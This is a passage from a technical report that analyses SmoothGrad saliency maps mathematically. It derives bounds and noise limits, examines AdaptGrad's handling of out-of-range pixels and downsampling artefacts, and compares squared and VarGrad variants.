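Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, and they appeal to theorems showing that networks can approximate any smooth function. But their argument needs the reverse, a smooth function that approximates the network, and it needs that function's higher derivatives not to grow too fast, which they do. If a softplus with β = 100, which is very close to a ReLU, replaces the unit above, then at σ = 0.2 the first correction lowers the slope by 0.009, while the actual smoothing lowers it by 0.31. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series for a softplus diverges at every pre-activation except zero, however small σ is.

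The heat equation still holds for ReLU networks because its Laplacian acts on G_σ, which is smooth for every σ above zero. The series instead uses the Laplacian of the unsmoothed G.

### How large the smoothed gradient can be

Variance also limits the length of the smoothed gradient. Suppose that the score never exceeds B in absolute value and satisfies the conditions for Stein's identity, G_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)ε]/σ². For any vector u of length 1,

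u·G_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)(u·ε)]/σ² ≤ B · E|u·ε|/σ².

The component u·ε is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, so its mean absolute value is σ√(2/π). Choosing u to point along G_σ(x) gives

‖G_σ(x)‖ ≤ B√(2/π)/σ.

Research on classifiers that average their predictions over noisy inputs uses the same bound, because a small change to the input cannot change a smoothed score much if its slope is gentle. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves it for σ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, and *GREAT Score* (2023) gives the version for any σ. Subtracting 1/2 from a score between 0 and 1 leaves the gradient unchanged and lowers B from 1 to 1/2, so the bound becomes 1/(σ√(2π)), the constant in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024). No smaller constant works, because smoothing a steep enough continuous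 approximation to a step gives a gradient as close to the bound as desired.

For a class probability and σ = 0.15, the whole smoothed gradient therefore has length at most 2.66, regardless of the network or the number of pixels. A second lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* leads to a tighter limit when the network is confident. If the probability averages p over the noisy inputs, the gradient's length is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is again the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. At p = 0.99 and σ = 0.15, this is 0.18. Probability maps must therefore be faint when the class probability stays close to 1 under the noise, although rescaling for display hides this. The logits of a ReLU network usually have no upper limit, so neither bound applies to them.

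### How fast the smoothed gradient can change

For logits, the corresponding result limits how quickly the map changes from one image to the next. It is the corrected form of Agarwal and colleagues' bound, and the proof is short. Suppose f is L-Lipschitz, so its gradient has length at most L wherever it exists.

Pick any vector u of length 1. The function u·G has absolute value at most L, so the argument for the first bound applies to it, with the derivative again falling on the Gaussian. The gradient of u·G_σ is therefore no longer than L√(2/π)/σ. Choosing u along the difference between the smoothed gradients at x and y gives

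‖G_σ(x) − G_σ(y)‖ ≤ (L√(2/π)/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

Doubling σ halves the maximum rate at which the smoothed gradient can change with the input. A single ReLU unit reaches only half of the bound that |x| attains, because its slope switches between 0 and L instead of between −L and L.

Other published bounds depend on the number of inputs, d. Psenka and colleagues bound the slope of a smoothed bounded function by B/σ times the average length of a d-dimensional standard normal vector, which is close to √d. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* bounds the rate of change of the smoothed gradient by L√d/σ, after conversion to this report's definition of σ. For a colour image with 150,528 inputs, both bounds are nearly 500 times as large as necessary, because their proofs use the length of the whole noise vector when only its component along one direction matters.

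The smoothed score can also depend strongly on dimension. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* also shows that f_σ can differ from f by up to Lσ√d, which is 58L for the colour image at σ = 0.15. The distance from x, for which L = 1, nearly reaches this bound because it is 0 at x and averages about 58 over the noisy copies. The smoothed score may therefore be far from the network's actual score at x, although its slope never exceeds L.

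### The actual rate of change at one image

These bounds describe the worst case. The Hessian of f_σ, its matrix of second derivatives, gives how fast the smoothed gradient actually changes near a particular image x. Entry (i, j) is the rate of change of the gradient's entry i with respect to input j, so a small step h from x changes the smoothed gradient by approximately the Hessian times h.

*SmoothHess* estimates this matrix by sampling the earlier formula, E[G_i(x + ε)ε_j]/σ². It then averages the result with its transpose, because the true Hessian is symmetric but a finite-sample estimate usually isn't. The full matrix for the colour image would have 22.7 billion entries. To find how the map changes along one direction h, averaging G(x + ε)(ε·h)/σ² is enough, and the result has only as many entries as the image.

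For a network with one hidden layer, differentiating the exact formula for G_σ gives the Hessian

Σ_j a_j w_j w_jᵀ · φ(z_j/(σ‖w_j‖))/(σ‖w_j‖).

Here w_jw_jᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of w_j. Only units whose boundaries lie within a few σ of the image contribute noticeably. In the earlier two-unit example, raising the first input of image A by 0.01 raises the first entry of the map by about 0.018 at σ = 0.2 and by 0.004 at σ = 1. The plain gradient would not change for this step, but it would jump by 1 if a larger step switched the unit off.

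The Hessian also improves predictions of the score near the image. *SmoothHess* compares three approximations of a CIFAR-10 logit by their average squared error at nearby points.

| Approximation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed gradient and Hessian | 0.00098 | 0.12 |

The smoothed gradient does much better than the plain one, as the best linear fit over a neighbourhood should. The further gain from the Hessian shows that the score still curves within that neighbourhood. These neighbourhoods are small by SmoothGrad's standards. The typical noise length σ√d is 8.3 for a CIFAR-10 image with inputs from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15. To cover a radius r, σ should therefore be r/√d. (The paper prints r/√d as the variance, but its own argument makes it the standard deviation.)

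When the score is bounded, the Hessian also has a worst-case bound. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives 2B/σ² as the maximum rate at which the smoothed gradient can change. One step of the proof replaces the average of ‖ε‖² by σ², but the average is dσ², so the step is correct only when d = 1. The bound still holds, and can be proved by considering one direction at a time. The second derivative of f_σ along a unit vector u is E[f(x + ε)((u·ε)² − σ²)]/σ⁴, which is at most 0.97B/σ² in magnitude in any dimension.

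*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses a related limit on curvature to calculate how far an input can move before a smoothed classifier changes its prediction. The improvement over using the smoothed probability alone was modest.

### The limit of very little noise

As σ tends to zero, G_σ(x) tends to the plain gradient G(x) wherever G is continuous, provided G does not grow too fast. In a ReLU network, G is continuous in the interior of each linear piece, so this holds for almost every input. How small σ must be depends on the distance from x to the nearest boundaries that affect the score, so a noise level that is negligible for one image may not be for another.

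On a boundary where linear pieces meet, the limit is instead the average of the pieces' gradients, each weighted by the share of directions that lead into its piece. Small noise lands in each piece with that probability. For example, a ReLU unit with pre-activation exactly zero has a smoothed gradient of w/2 at every σ, although software usually reports a plain gradient of 0 there.

For example, let f(x, y) be the smaller of ReLU(x) and ReLU(y). Around the origin, the gradient is (1, 0) in one eighth of all directions, (0, 1) in another eighth and (0, 0) in the rest. The limit at the origin is therefore (1/8, 1/8).

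Both limits belong to the Clarke subdifferential, which contains all weighted averages of the gradients that occur arbitrarily close to a point. For a ReLU at its kink, it contains every slope from 0 to 1. *Graphical stability of set-valued integrals under measure perturbations* (2026) proves more generally that, for any locally Lipschitz function, gradients of smoothed versions are consistent with the Clarke subdifferential as the noise shrinks to zero.

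The theorem doesn't guarantee that the smoothed gradient has a single limit as σ shrinks. For example, the function f(x) = x sin(ln|x|), with f(0) = 0, is Lipschitz but repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales around zero, so its smoothed gradient at zero keeps oscillating between about −0.89 and 0.89. This cannot happen with a finite ReLU network, because close enough to any point the network consists of finitely many linear pieces that meet there.

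### The limit of very large noise

At the other extreme, the outcome depends on which score the map explains.

| Score | As σ tends to 0 | As σ tends to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Wavy function | The plain gradient | 1, the slope of the trend |
| One ReLU unit at its kink | w/2 | w/2 |
| Logit of a ReLU network, inside a linear piece | The plain gradient | The same vector for every image |
| Class probability, where its gradient is continuous | The plain gradient | 0 |

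As shown earlier, the common vector for logits is the smoothed gradient of the network without its biases at an all-zero input. This vector is generally not zero, so a logit map at very large σ has a definite pattern, but the pattern carries no information about the particular image. Probabilities are bounded, so the length of their smoothed gradient falls at least as fast as 1/σ. A probability map therefore shrinks toward zero as σ grows, and rescaling it for display eventually magnifies little more than sampling error.

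### Why an entry can change sign

Between the two extremes, a pixel's influence can switch from positive to negative. Take a network with one input and two units,

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.05) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.2).

The score is flat up to x = −0.05, rises with slope 1 until x = 0.2, and then falls with slope −1. At x = 0 the smoothed gradient is Φ(0.05/σ) − 2Φ(−0.2/σ).

| σ | 0 (plain gradient) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.5 | Infinity |
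|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G_σ at x = 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.50 |

The score rises from 0.05 at x = 0 to 0.15 at x = 0.1, then falls to −0.15 at x = 0.6. The positive and negative entries are both correct, but they are slopes over regions of different widths. At σ = 0.05, the smoothed gradient is the slope of the best linear fit to the score over inputs mostly within 0.1 of x. At σ = 0.5, the fit covers a region ten times as wide, where the fall outweighs the rise, so the slope is negative.

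At about σ = 0.34 the entry is zero, so a map made at that noise level would rank the input as irrelevant, although the score depends on it throughout the rising and falling stretches. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that any entry that varies continuously with σ must pass through zero whenever it changes sign.

Gaussian smoothing cannot change the sign of a single frequency component, because it multiplies the component by a positive number. The sign of the smoothed gradient changes when a fast component shrinks below a slower one that points the other way. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that signs can change with the uniform kernel behind Integrated Gradients, for which even one frequency is enough. Signs can also change under SmoothGrad, but their proof doesn't carry over directly because the kernel is different.

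They also computed SmoothGrad maps for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at three noise levels, one of them zero, and marked the pixels whose sign differed from that in the noisiest map. Some pixels changed sign, but part of this could be sampling error, since a finite average can take either sign when the smoothed derivative is close to zero. A sign change is good evidence of an effect of σ only if the pixel's average is several standard errors from zero at both noise levels.

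## Noise that remains however many samples are taken

A SmoothGrad map can stay grainy even after 50,000 samples. More samples reduce only the sampling error, so any grain that remains as n grows is in the smoothed gradient G_σ itself. In the earlier example of a linear score with alternating weights, all of the grain remains.

To see how much of a map's visual noise would remain with more samples, we can make two maps of the same image using independent noise vectors. Their sampling errors are independent and have mean zero, so the expected product of the two maps' values at a pixel is the square of the smoothed gradient there. We then sum these products over all pixels and divide by the average of the two maps' sums of squares. The result estimates the share of the map's squared values that more samples would not remove.

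Researchers have proposed different causes for the noise that remains. *AdaptGrad* attributes it to noisy copies of the input whose pixel values fall outside the valid range, while other work traces regular patterns in the gradient to the network's downsampling layers.

### Pixels outside the valid range

SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise can push pixel values outside the valid range, for example to 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula of Smilkov and colleagues allows such values, and Captum's code adds the noise without limiting the result. *AdaptGrad* treats the gradients at these inputs as extra noise that the smoothing itself introduces. The paper reports that for 1,000 ImageNet images, with a noise level of α = 0.2 and n = 50, 12.62% of pixel values fell outside the range and every image was affected.

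The figure of 100% was inevitable. At this noise level, even a uniform mid-grey picture, whose values are as far from both limits as possible, would have about 1,870 of its 150,528 values out of range in each noisy copy. The percentage of pixel values out of range is more informative, and a short calculation predicts it roughly.

Suppose that pixel values are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, and that the noise added to one of them is 0.3. The value leaves the range only if it started above 0.7, which has a probability of 0.3. In general, noise ε pushes a uniform pixel value out with probability |ε|, as long as |ε| is below 1. The average probability is therefore practically E|ε|, which for Gaussian noise is

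α√(2/π) ≈ 0.8α.

At α = 0.2 this gives 0.1596, which matches the theoretical value in the *AdaptGrad* paper. For the 10 to 20% noise that Smilkov and colleagues recommended, it predicts that 8 to 16% of values fall outside the range.

The measured 12.62% is somewhat lower than 15.96%, which suggests that photographs have fewer values near the limits than a uniform distribution would. The measured percentage also depends on how the range is defined. After the usual ImageNet normalisation, pure white is 2.25 in the red channel and 2.64 in the blue one, so applying the overall range of −2.12 to 2.64 to every channel would miss impossible red values between 2.25 and 2.64.

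### A different noise level for every pixel

AdaptGrad gives each input value its own standard deviation, based on its distance from the nearest limit:

σ_i = min(x_i − x_min, x_max − x_i) / (√2 · erf⁻¹((1 + c)/2)).

Here c is a chosen confidence level and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. A Gaussian variable lies within t standard deviations of its mean with probability erf(t/√2). At c = 0.95 the denominator is about 2.24. The table compares the result with ordinary SmoothGrad at σ = 0.2.

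| Pixel value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptGrad's σ_i | 0 | 0.045 | 0.112 | 0.223 |
| Out of range with AdaptGrad | 0% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Out of range with SmoothGrad | 50% | 31% | 10.6% | 1.2% |

At a confidence of c = 0.95, the formula allows at most 2.5% of the noisy values to leave the range, rather than the 5% that the confidence would suggest. The error function already covers both tails of the distribution, so inserting (1 + c)/2 = 0.975 instead of c halves the permitted share. With c itself, the denominator would be 1.96 and every σ_i would be 14% larger.

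If pixel values are uniformly distributed, AdaptGrad cuts the average share of noisy values outside the range from 16%, under SmoothGrad at σ = 0.2, to about 1.3%. It does this by adding less noise to dark and bright pixels. Pixels with values between about 0.45 and 0.55 receive more noise than under SmoothGrad, so their noisy values fall outside the range more often.

*AdaptGrad* also reports sparser maps than SmoothGrad on three networks. A map is sparse if a small share of its pixels holds most of its total brightness, so grain spread across the background lowers sparseness. But sparseness does not measure accuracy, since a map with one randomly chosen bright pixel would have a nearly perfect sparseness score.

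AdaptGrad also changes the amount of noise. If pixel values are uniformly distributed, its average σ_i is 0.112, which is 56% of SmoothGrad's 0.2. Less noise changes the smoothed gradient and usually reduces the sampling error at the same n. Either effect could make the map sparser even if out-of-range pixels did no harm.

Shuffling the σ_i values among the pixels would separate these effects. The total noise would stay the same, but about 9% of uniformly distributed pixel values would leave the valid range instead of 1.3%. If the shuffled version's maps were as sparse as AdaptGrad's, the reduction in noise would explain the result. If they were much less sparse, keeping values within the valid range would explain it.

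### Whether out-of-range gradients are noise

A network computes a score and a gradient for any list of numbers, including lists that don't describe a picture. The Gaussian convolution averages over the gradients at all these inputs, and SmoothGrad still converges to exactly G ∗ p_σ. The mathematics gives no reason to treat gradients differently when the input isn't a picture, so calling them noise is a judgement about which inputs an explanation should cover.

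SmoothGrad's map can depend on behaviour of the score that never affects a prediction. For example, one score might equal x everywhere, while another equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond it. The two agree on every valid input. At a white pixel, where x = 1, the smoothed slope of the first score is 1 at every σ, but the smoothed slope of the second is about 1/2 because half of the noisy copies land on its flat part.

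Making the score clip every out-of-range value to the nearest limit before applying the network removes this dependence and keeps the convolution. The network then receives only valid images. Because clipping is Lipschitz, the smoothed gradient for a ReLU network is still the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed score. However, a clipped value has a derivative of zero, so pure black and pure white pixels lose about half of their gradients and look less important.

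*Trustworthy Machine Learning* requires noisy images to stay in range. Another way to follow this rule is to clip each noisy image and then take the network's gradient at the clipped image. Black and white pixels then keep all their gradients, but noise can only brighten a black pixel, by 0.06 on average at σ = 0.15, and can only darken a white one. The noise distribution now depends on the image, so the limit is no longer a convolution.

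Checking that pixel values are in the valid range is also a weak test of whether an image is realistic. A photograph covered in strong grain can pass this test and still look like nothing in an ordinary training set. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, argue more broadly that the inputs used for averaging should follow the distribution of natural images. They propose deleting pixels at random, typically 70% of them, instead of adding noise.

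Their theoretical argument goes too far. They want maps that carry as much information as possible about the image being explained, and they derive that the best samples come from the distribution of natural images. Taken literally, this means using the same samples for every photograph, so the average gradient would also be the same for every photograph and would carry no information about any of them.

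Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images with random Gaussian noise and random changes in brightness, and found that SmoothGrad's maps got worse. They conclude that the network had learned to ignore the noise. Smilkov and colleagues had found the opposite in 2017. In their experiment, training with noise made the maps cleaner, and combining it with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. Both groups judged the maps by looking at examples, and Luo and colleagues changed brightness as well as noise, so neither experiment establishes whether unfamiliar inputs cause the noise that remains in the maps.

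### What AdaptGrad converges to

For a fixed image, AdaptGrad's standard deviations are fixed. Its average therefore converges to the gradient of f smoothed with a Gaussian that is wider for some pixels than for others, and the standard-error formula still applies.

Across images, the kernel changes with x. A convolution uses the same kernel everywhere, so AdaptGrad's limit is not a convolution of the gradient field. Nor is it, in general, the gradient of any single smoothed function. For example, let

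f(x, y) = x²y,

with gradient (2xy, x²), and consider inputs between 0 and 0.5. AdaptGrad's noise in x has standard deviation x/2.24. Averaging 2xy leaves it unchanged because the two noise values are independent. Averaging x² adds the variance of the noise, which is about 0.2x². The limit is therefore

(2xy, 1.2x²).

If this vector were the gradient of some function, the derivative of its first entry with respect to y would equal the derivative of its second entry with respect to x, since both would be the same mixed second derivative. These derivatives are 2x and 2.4x, so the vector is not a gradient. With constant σ, the second entry would be x² + σ², and both derivatives would be 2x.

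A varying kernel also invalidates the earlier bound on how fast the smoothed gradient can change between images. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.01), moving a dark pixel from 0.005 to 0.02 raises the smoothed slope only from 0.49 to 0.52 with SmoothGrad at σ = 0.2. With AdaptGrad, the slope jumps from 0.01 to 0.87 because the method adds hardly any noise so close to black. If an image contains only pure black and pure white, every σ_i is zero and AdaptGrad returns the plain gradient, however noisy that is.

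A similar problem occurs in randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's decisions over noisy inputs to guarantee that small input changes cannot alter the prediction. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that in high dimensions this guarantee holds only if the noise level varies very slowly between inputs, and notes that some earlier work varied it without mathematical justification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) preserves the guarantee by keeping the variance constant throughout the region it covers. AdaptGrad offers no such guarantee, and its noise also varies between pixels, so these theorems do not apply to it directly. But they show that results for a constant σ need a new proof when σ depends on the input.

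### How local the average is

Smilkov and colleagues described SmoothGrad as approximating a "local average" of the gradient. For images, the word "local" can mislead, because the noisy copies do not lie close to the original.

The squared length of the noise vector is the sum of the squares of d Gaussian values. Its mean is dσ² and its standard deviation is σ²√(2d), so the length is close to σ√d and varies by only about 0.7σ. With 150,528 input values, the length is about 388σ. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calls this the "thin shell" phenomenon, and *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) describes the noise as roughly uniform on a sphere.

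The Gaussian gives images near the original the largest weight per unit of volume, but they do not dominate the average, because in high dimensions far more volume lies far from the original than near it. For the colour image, the probability that a noise vector has less than half the typical length is below 1 in 10^20,000, so in practice no sample comes that close.

At σ = 0.15, every noisy copy is about 58 away from the original. Turning 2.25% of the input values from black to white would move an image equally far. Two noisy copies are about 82 apart, farther than either is from the original. AdaptGrad's samples are also far from the original, typically 50 away for uniform pixels, compared with 78 for SmoothGrad at α = 0.2.

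Along any fixed direction, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only σ, as with the single ReLU unit earlier. SmoothGrad is therefore a local average for a unit that responds to one weighted sum of the pixels.

Noise can switch off a score that depends on many directions at once. Suppose a score detects smooth surfaces, such as a clear sky, by averaging the squared differences of 75,264 separate pairs of neighbouring input values to get a roughness m, then returning ReLU(0.02 − m). For a sky with m = 0.001, the score is positive. Independent noise with standard deviation σ adds 2σ² to the expected squared difference of each pair, so at σ = 0.15 the roughness rises to about 0.046. Because there are so many pairs, the roughness varies by only about 0.0002 between noisy copies. The score is therefore zero in practically every copy, and the smoothed gradient is practically zero however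 many samples we take. Unlike the plain gradient, SmoothGrad shows what the detector responds to in grainy photographs rather than in the actual photograph.

A picture can remain recognisable even when the noise vector added to it is long. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows a hummingbird at two resolutions with the same noise of σ = 0.5, and the bird is much easier to recognise in the larger picture, where the noise vector is longer. Doubling the width and height doubles the length of the noise vector, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* cautions against relying on this visual impression, because a higher dimension also gives noise more directions in which to move an image out of the set of natural images. Which effect matters more depends on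 the network. A network that averages neighbouring pixels early on will cancel much of the noise, while one that responds to fine texture will react to it strongly.

SmoothGrad is therefore more accurately described as averaging gradients over images that are far from the input in total distance but differ from it by only about σ in any single direction. If the remaining grain comes from how the network responds to the texture the noise adds, keeping pixels within their valid range will not remove it.

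### Patterns from downsampling layers

Regular grain can also come from the network's design. Most image networks shrink the image in several steps as they process it. One common way is a convolution with stride 2, in which a small grid of weights moves across the image two pixels at a time instead of one. (This spatial convolution inside the network is unrelated to the Gaussian convolution over whole images.)

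Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a simple example. Take a 16-by-16 image, apply the 2-by-2 weights

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 |

with stride 2, and add up all the outputs. The blocks don't overlap, so each pixel meets only one of the four weights. The gradient repeats the same 2-by-2 pattern across the image, with −1 at every fourth pixel and 1 at the rest. The score is linear, so SmoothGrad reproduces the pattern exactly at any σ, and AdaptGrad does too.

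The gradient can vary between neighboring pixels even when all the weights are positive. For example, if a 3-by-3 grid of weights, all equal to 1, moves with stride 2, its positions overlap unevenly. Away from the edges, each pixel falls under one, two or four positions, so the gradient alternates between 1, 2 and 4.

Max-pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest value in each small block, so its gradient goes entirely to that pixel. If the four values in a block are nearly equal, the plain gradient might be (1, 0, 0, 0). Noise much larger than their differences makes each pixel the largest about a quarter of the time, so the smoothed gradient is close to 1/4 at every pixel. SmoothGrad can therefore even out patterns that depend on small differences between pixels, but it cannot remove patterns that are the same in every noisy copy.

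Both kinds of layer affect the gradient in real networks. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gradient's variation across the picture was fine-grained at each layer of a ResNet-50. This share jumped at each max-pooling step as the gradient passed backwards through the network, and an untrained network showed a similar trend. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made a clear difference. Since the untrained network had learned nothing about images, much of the fine-grained variation must come from the architecture.

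Herdt and colleagues used SmoothGrad, with 20 samples and σ = 0.2, to average maps of the gradient with respect to a hidden layer's values instead of the pixels. A checkerboard pattern was still visible. They then replaced every stride-2 convolution except the first with a smoother form of downsampling, and trained the replacements to reproduce the original layers' outputs. For gradient maps, this reduced total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels, by 31.5% on average. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%.

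This is good evidence that downsampling produces grain which SmoothGrad leaves in place, but it does not show how much of the grain would remain however many samples were taken. Some sampling error remains with 20 samples, and it can also have a checkerboard pattern because every noisy gradient passes through the same layers. Repeating the measurement with many more samples would distinguish this error from the grain that persists. The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary pixel maps, because it left the first downsampling layer unchanged.

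The original network is more sensitive to some positions than to others, so the checkerboard is not an error in the gradient. Herdt and colleagues tested this with deletion, which removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the predicted probability falls. They used DeepLIFT, another attribution method, on hidden layers of the ImageNet models. The deletion score was 11.8% higher (worse) for the modified networks. They suggest this is likely because the original network relies on fewer pixels, since its downsampling gives some of them more weight.

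Muzellec and colleagues instead removed fine detail from each gradient with a spatial filter before averaging. On a ResNet-50, this raised SmoothGrad's faithfulness, a score that combines deletion with the reverse test of adding pixels back, from 0.23 to 0.37. The plain gradient improved less, from 0.18 to 0.28. SmoothGrad had therefore left in much fine detail that did not help on this test. However, they chose the filter's strength to maximise the same score on other images, and a second measure of fidelity did not improve. The filter would also remove fine-grained sampling error, so the gain does not come only from correcting the limit.

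Vision transformers have similar patterns for a different reason. They cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and apply the same linear map to each. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues' *DAVE* (2026) describes grid-like artefacts that come from this step and from the attention layers, are stable across inputs, and remain visible in SmoothGrad maps. Swin is a transformer that processes an image in small windows, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports gradient texture aligned with those windows, although only as a visual observation.

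Wróbel and colleagues suppress the grid by averaging over slightly rotated copies of the image as well as noisy ones. They turn each map back before averaging, so the object stays in place while the grid moves. On four transformers, their method scored 51 to 66% in a test of whether maps highlight the right object. SmoothGrad scored 30 to 34%, within two percentage points of unsmoothed Input × Gradient. The rotations do not account for the whole improvement, because the method also discards part of the gradient.

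The stride-2 example shows why shifting the image removes the pattern but adding noise doesn't. Shifting the image by zero or one pixel in each direction, wrapping pixels around at the edges, gives four versions. After we shift their gradient maps back, each of the four weights has applied to every pixel once, so the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/2 everywhere. This average is a different quantity from the Gaussian convolution of the gradient, and it no longer shows that the network weights one pixel in four differently from the rest.

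## What changes when gradients are squared or lose their sign

Much of the software that offers SmoothGrad squares each gradient, or takes its absolute value, before averaging. Positive and negative values then no longer cancel, and the average converges to a different limit than the average of signed gradients does.

### Absolute values before or after the average

Suppose pixel A's derivative is 4 at half the noisy copies and −2 at the other half, while pixel B's derivative is always 2.

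| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the average | 1 | 2 |
| Average of the absolute values | 3 | 2 |
| Average of the squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 10 | 4 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 9 | 0 |

Pixel B ranks higher if the absolute value comes after the average, and pixel A ranks higher in the other three rows. The order of the two steps therefore affects the ranking, even though squaring a single finished map would not change its ranking by absolute value.

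Papers use the name SmoothGrad for several of these quantities. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* shows the absolute value of the average for its CIFAR-10 photographs, while Sarpong and Commey average absolute values. In *BayesGrad*, Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018) explain networks that classify molecules. They average the length of each atom's gradient vector, which also removes the sign before averaging. In their test, where the important atoms were those in a pyridine ring, this averaging raised the score for finding them only from 0.506 to 0.514, while the score varied by about 0.04 between trained models.

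Only the signed average is, in general, the gradient of a smoothed function. Sarpong and Commey make this point in their July 2026 taxonomy of additive attribution methods, on the grounds that an average of absolute values differs from the absolute value of an average. That rules out f_σ, but a simple example rules out every other function too. Let f(x, y) = xy, whose gradient is (y, x). The average of squares converges to

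(y² + σ², x² + σ²).

The average of squared gradients fails the test applied earlier to AdaptGrad's limit, because the derivative of its first entry with respect to y is 2y, while the derivative of its second entry with respect to x is 2x. The average of absolute values also fails, because the corresponding derivatives are 2Φ(y/σ) − 1 and 2Φ(x/σ) − 1.

The taxonomy also mistakenly describes VarGrad as an estimator of a smoothed model's gradient. For a linear score with weights w, every smoothed version has gradient w, but VarGrad is zero at every pixel.

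### The limit of SmoothGrad-Squared

The argument for the signed average also applies to G², the entrywise square of G. If the entries of G² have finite expectation, as they do for ReLU networks, SmoothGrad-Squared converges to (G² ∗ p_σ)(x).

To compare this with the signed limit, write g for one entry of the gradient at a noisy copy and m for its expectation, which is the same entry of G_σ(x). The variance of g is

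E[(g − m)²] = E[g²] − 2m·E[g] + m² = E[g²] − m².

Writing V_σ for the limit of VarGrad, we get

(G² ∗ p_σ)(x) = G_σ(x)² + V_σ(x).

For pixel A above, this is 10 = 1 + 9. The squared map adds the square of the mean gradient to the gradient's variance, so a pixel can be bright because of either.

V_σ is also s², the variance that causes SmoothGrad's sampling error, so the signed average needs many samples at pixels that are bright under VarGrad.

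SmoothGrad-Squared needs fewer samples than SmoothGrad when positive and negative gradients mostly cancel. If g is Gaussian with mean zero, the signed average of n samples is entirely sampling error, while the average of their squares has a relative standard error of √(2/n), or 28% at 25 samples.

### Opposite signs on a sine wave

Let f(x) = sin(kx), with gradient k cos(kx). The signed average converges to k exp(−k²σ²/2) cos(kx), which vanishes as σ grows. The squared gradient is

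k² cos²(kx) = (k²/2)(1 + cos(2kx)).

Squaring has split the wave into a constant and a wave of twice the frequency. Gaussian smoothing leaves the constant alone and shrinks the wave, so SmoothGrad-Squared converges to

(k²/2)(1 + exp(−2k²σ²) cos(2kx)).

As σ grows, this tends to k²/2 at every x. The table gives the limits at x = 0.

| kσ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average, divided by k | 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
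| SmoothGrad-Squared, divided by k² | 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| VarGrad, divided by k² | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

At small σ the squared map is nearly the square of the plain gradient. At large σ nearly all of it is variance.

Squaring therefore keeps the fluctuation that SmoothGrad was meant to remove. For the earlier wavy function x + 0.05 sin(60x), the signed limit is close to 1 at σ = 0.05, while the squared limit is about 5.5. For the steady function 2x, the squared limit is 4. The squared map therefore ranks the wavy function's input above the steady one's, although a large change in the steady function's input changes the score about twice as much.

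Signed averaging, however, can miss a real effect, because with symmetric noise it reflects only the part of the score that changes by opposite amounts on opposite sides of x. For f(x) = −x² at x = 0, any change to the input lowers the score, but the slopes on the two sides cancel, so the signed average is 0 for every σ. The squared average is 4σ². Mehrpanah and colleagues count this difference as a reason to prefer squares.

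### Whether VarGrad ignores the gradient

Seo and colleagues also derived a Taylor series for VarGrad, similar to the SmoothGrad series described earlier. The plain gradient G(x) cancels out, leaving only higher derivatives, so they conclude that VarGrad "is independent of the gradient of the score function".

Adding a linear function w·x to the score adds w to the gradient at every input, and this constant cancels in the variance. VarGrad therefore depends on how the gradient differs between inputs, and the gradient at x alone does not determine it.

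But VarGrad still depends on the gradient field, as its definition makes plain. For a single ReLU unit with weights w, each noisy gradient is w with probability Φ and 0 otherwise, where Φ stands for Φ(z/(σ‖w‖)) as before. VarGrad's limit for pixel i is then

w_i² · Φ(1 − Φ).

This ranks the pixels in the same order as the absolute value of the unit's own gradient. With a pre-activation of 0.1, weights of length 1 and σ = 0.2, the common factor is 0.21. The series gives 0 because, like the SmoothGrad series, it misses the kink.

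The series is also incomplete for smooth scores, because its proof omits the covariances between terms of different even orders, such as ε² and ε⁴, and between terms of different odd orders. For the sine at x = 0, the correct expansion of VarGrad begins k⁶σ⁴/2 − k⁸σ⁶/2, but the published series lacks the second term. The omission does not affect the cancellation of G(x).

### A frequency formula for squared gradients

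The spectral study by Mehrpanah and colleagues gives a formula for how noise filters the squared gradient:

E[G(x + ε)²] = 4π² ∫ ‖ω‖² S_f(ω) S_√p(ω) dω.

S_f is the power spectrum of the score, meaning the squared size of its component at each frequency, and S_√p is the power spectrum of the square root of the noise density. Frequencies count cycles here, so k equals 2πω. For Gaussian noise, the formula turns into a band-pass filter that multiplies S_f by

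‖ω‖² exp(−8π²σ²‖ω‖²).

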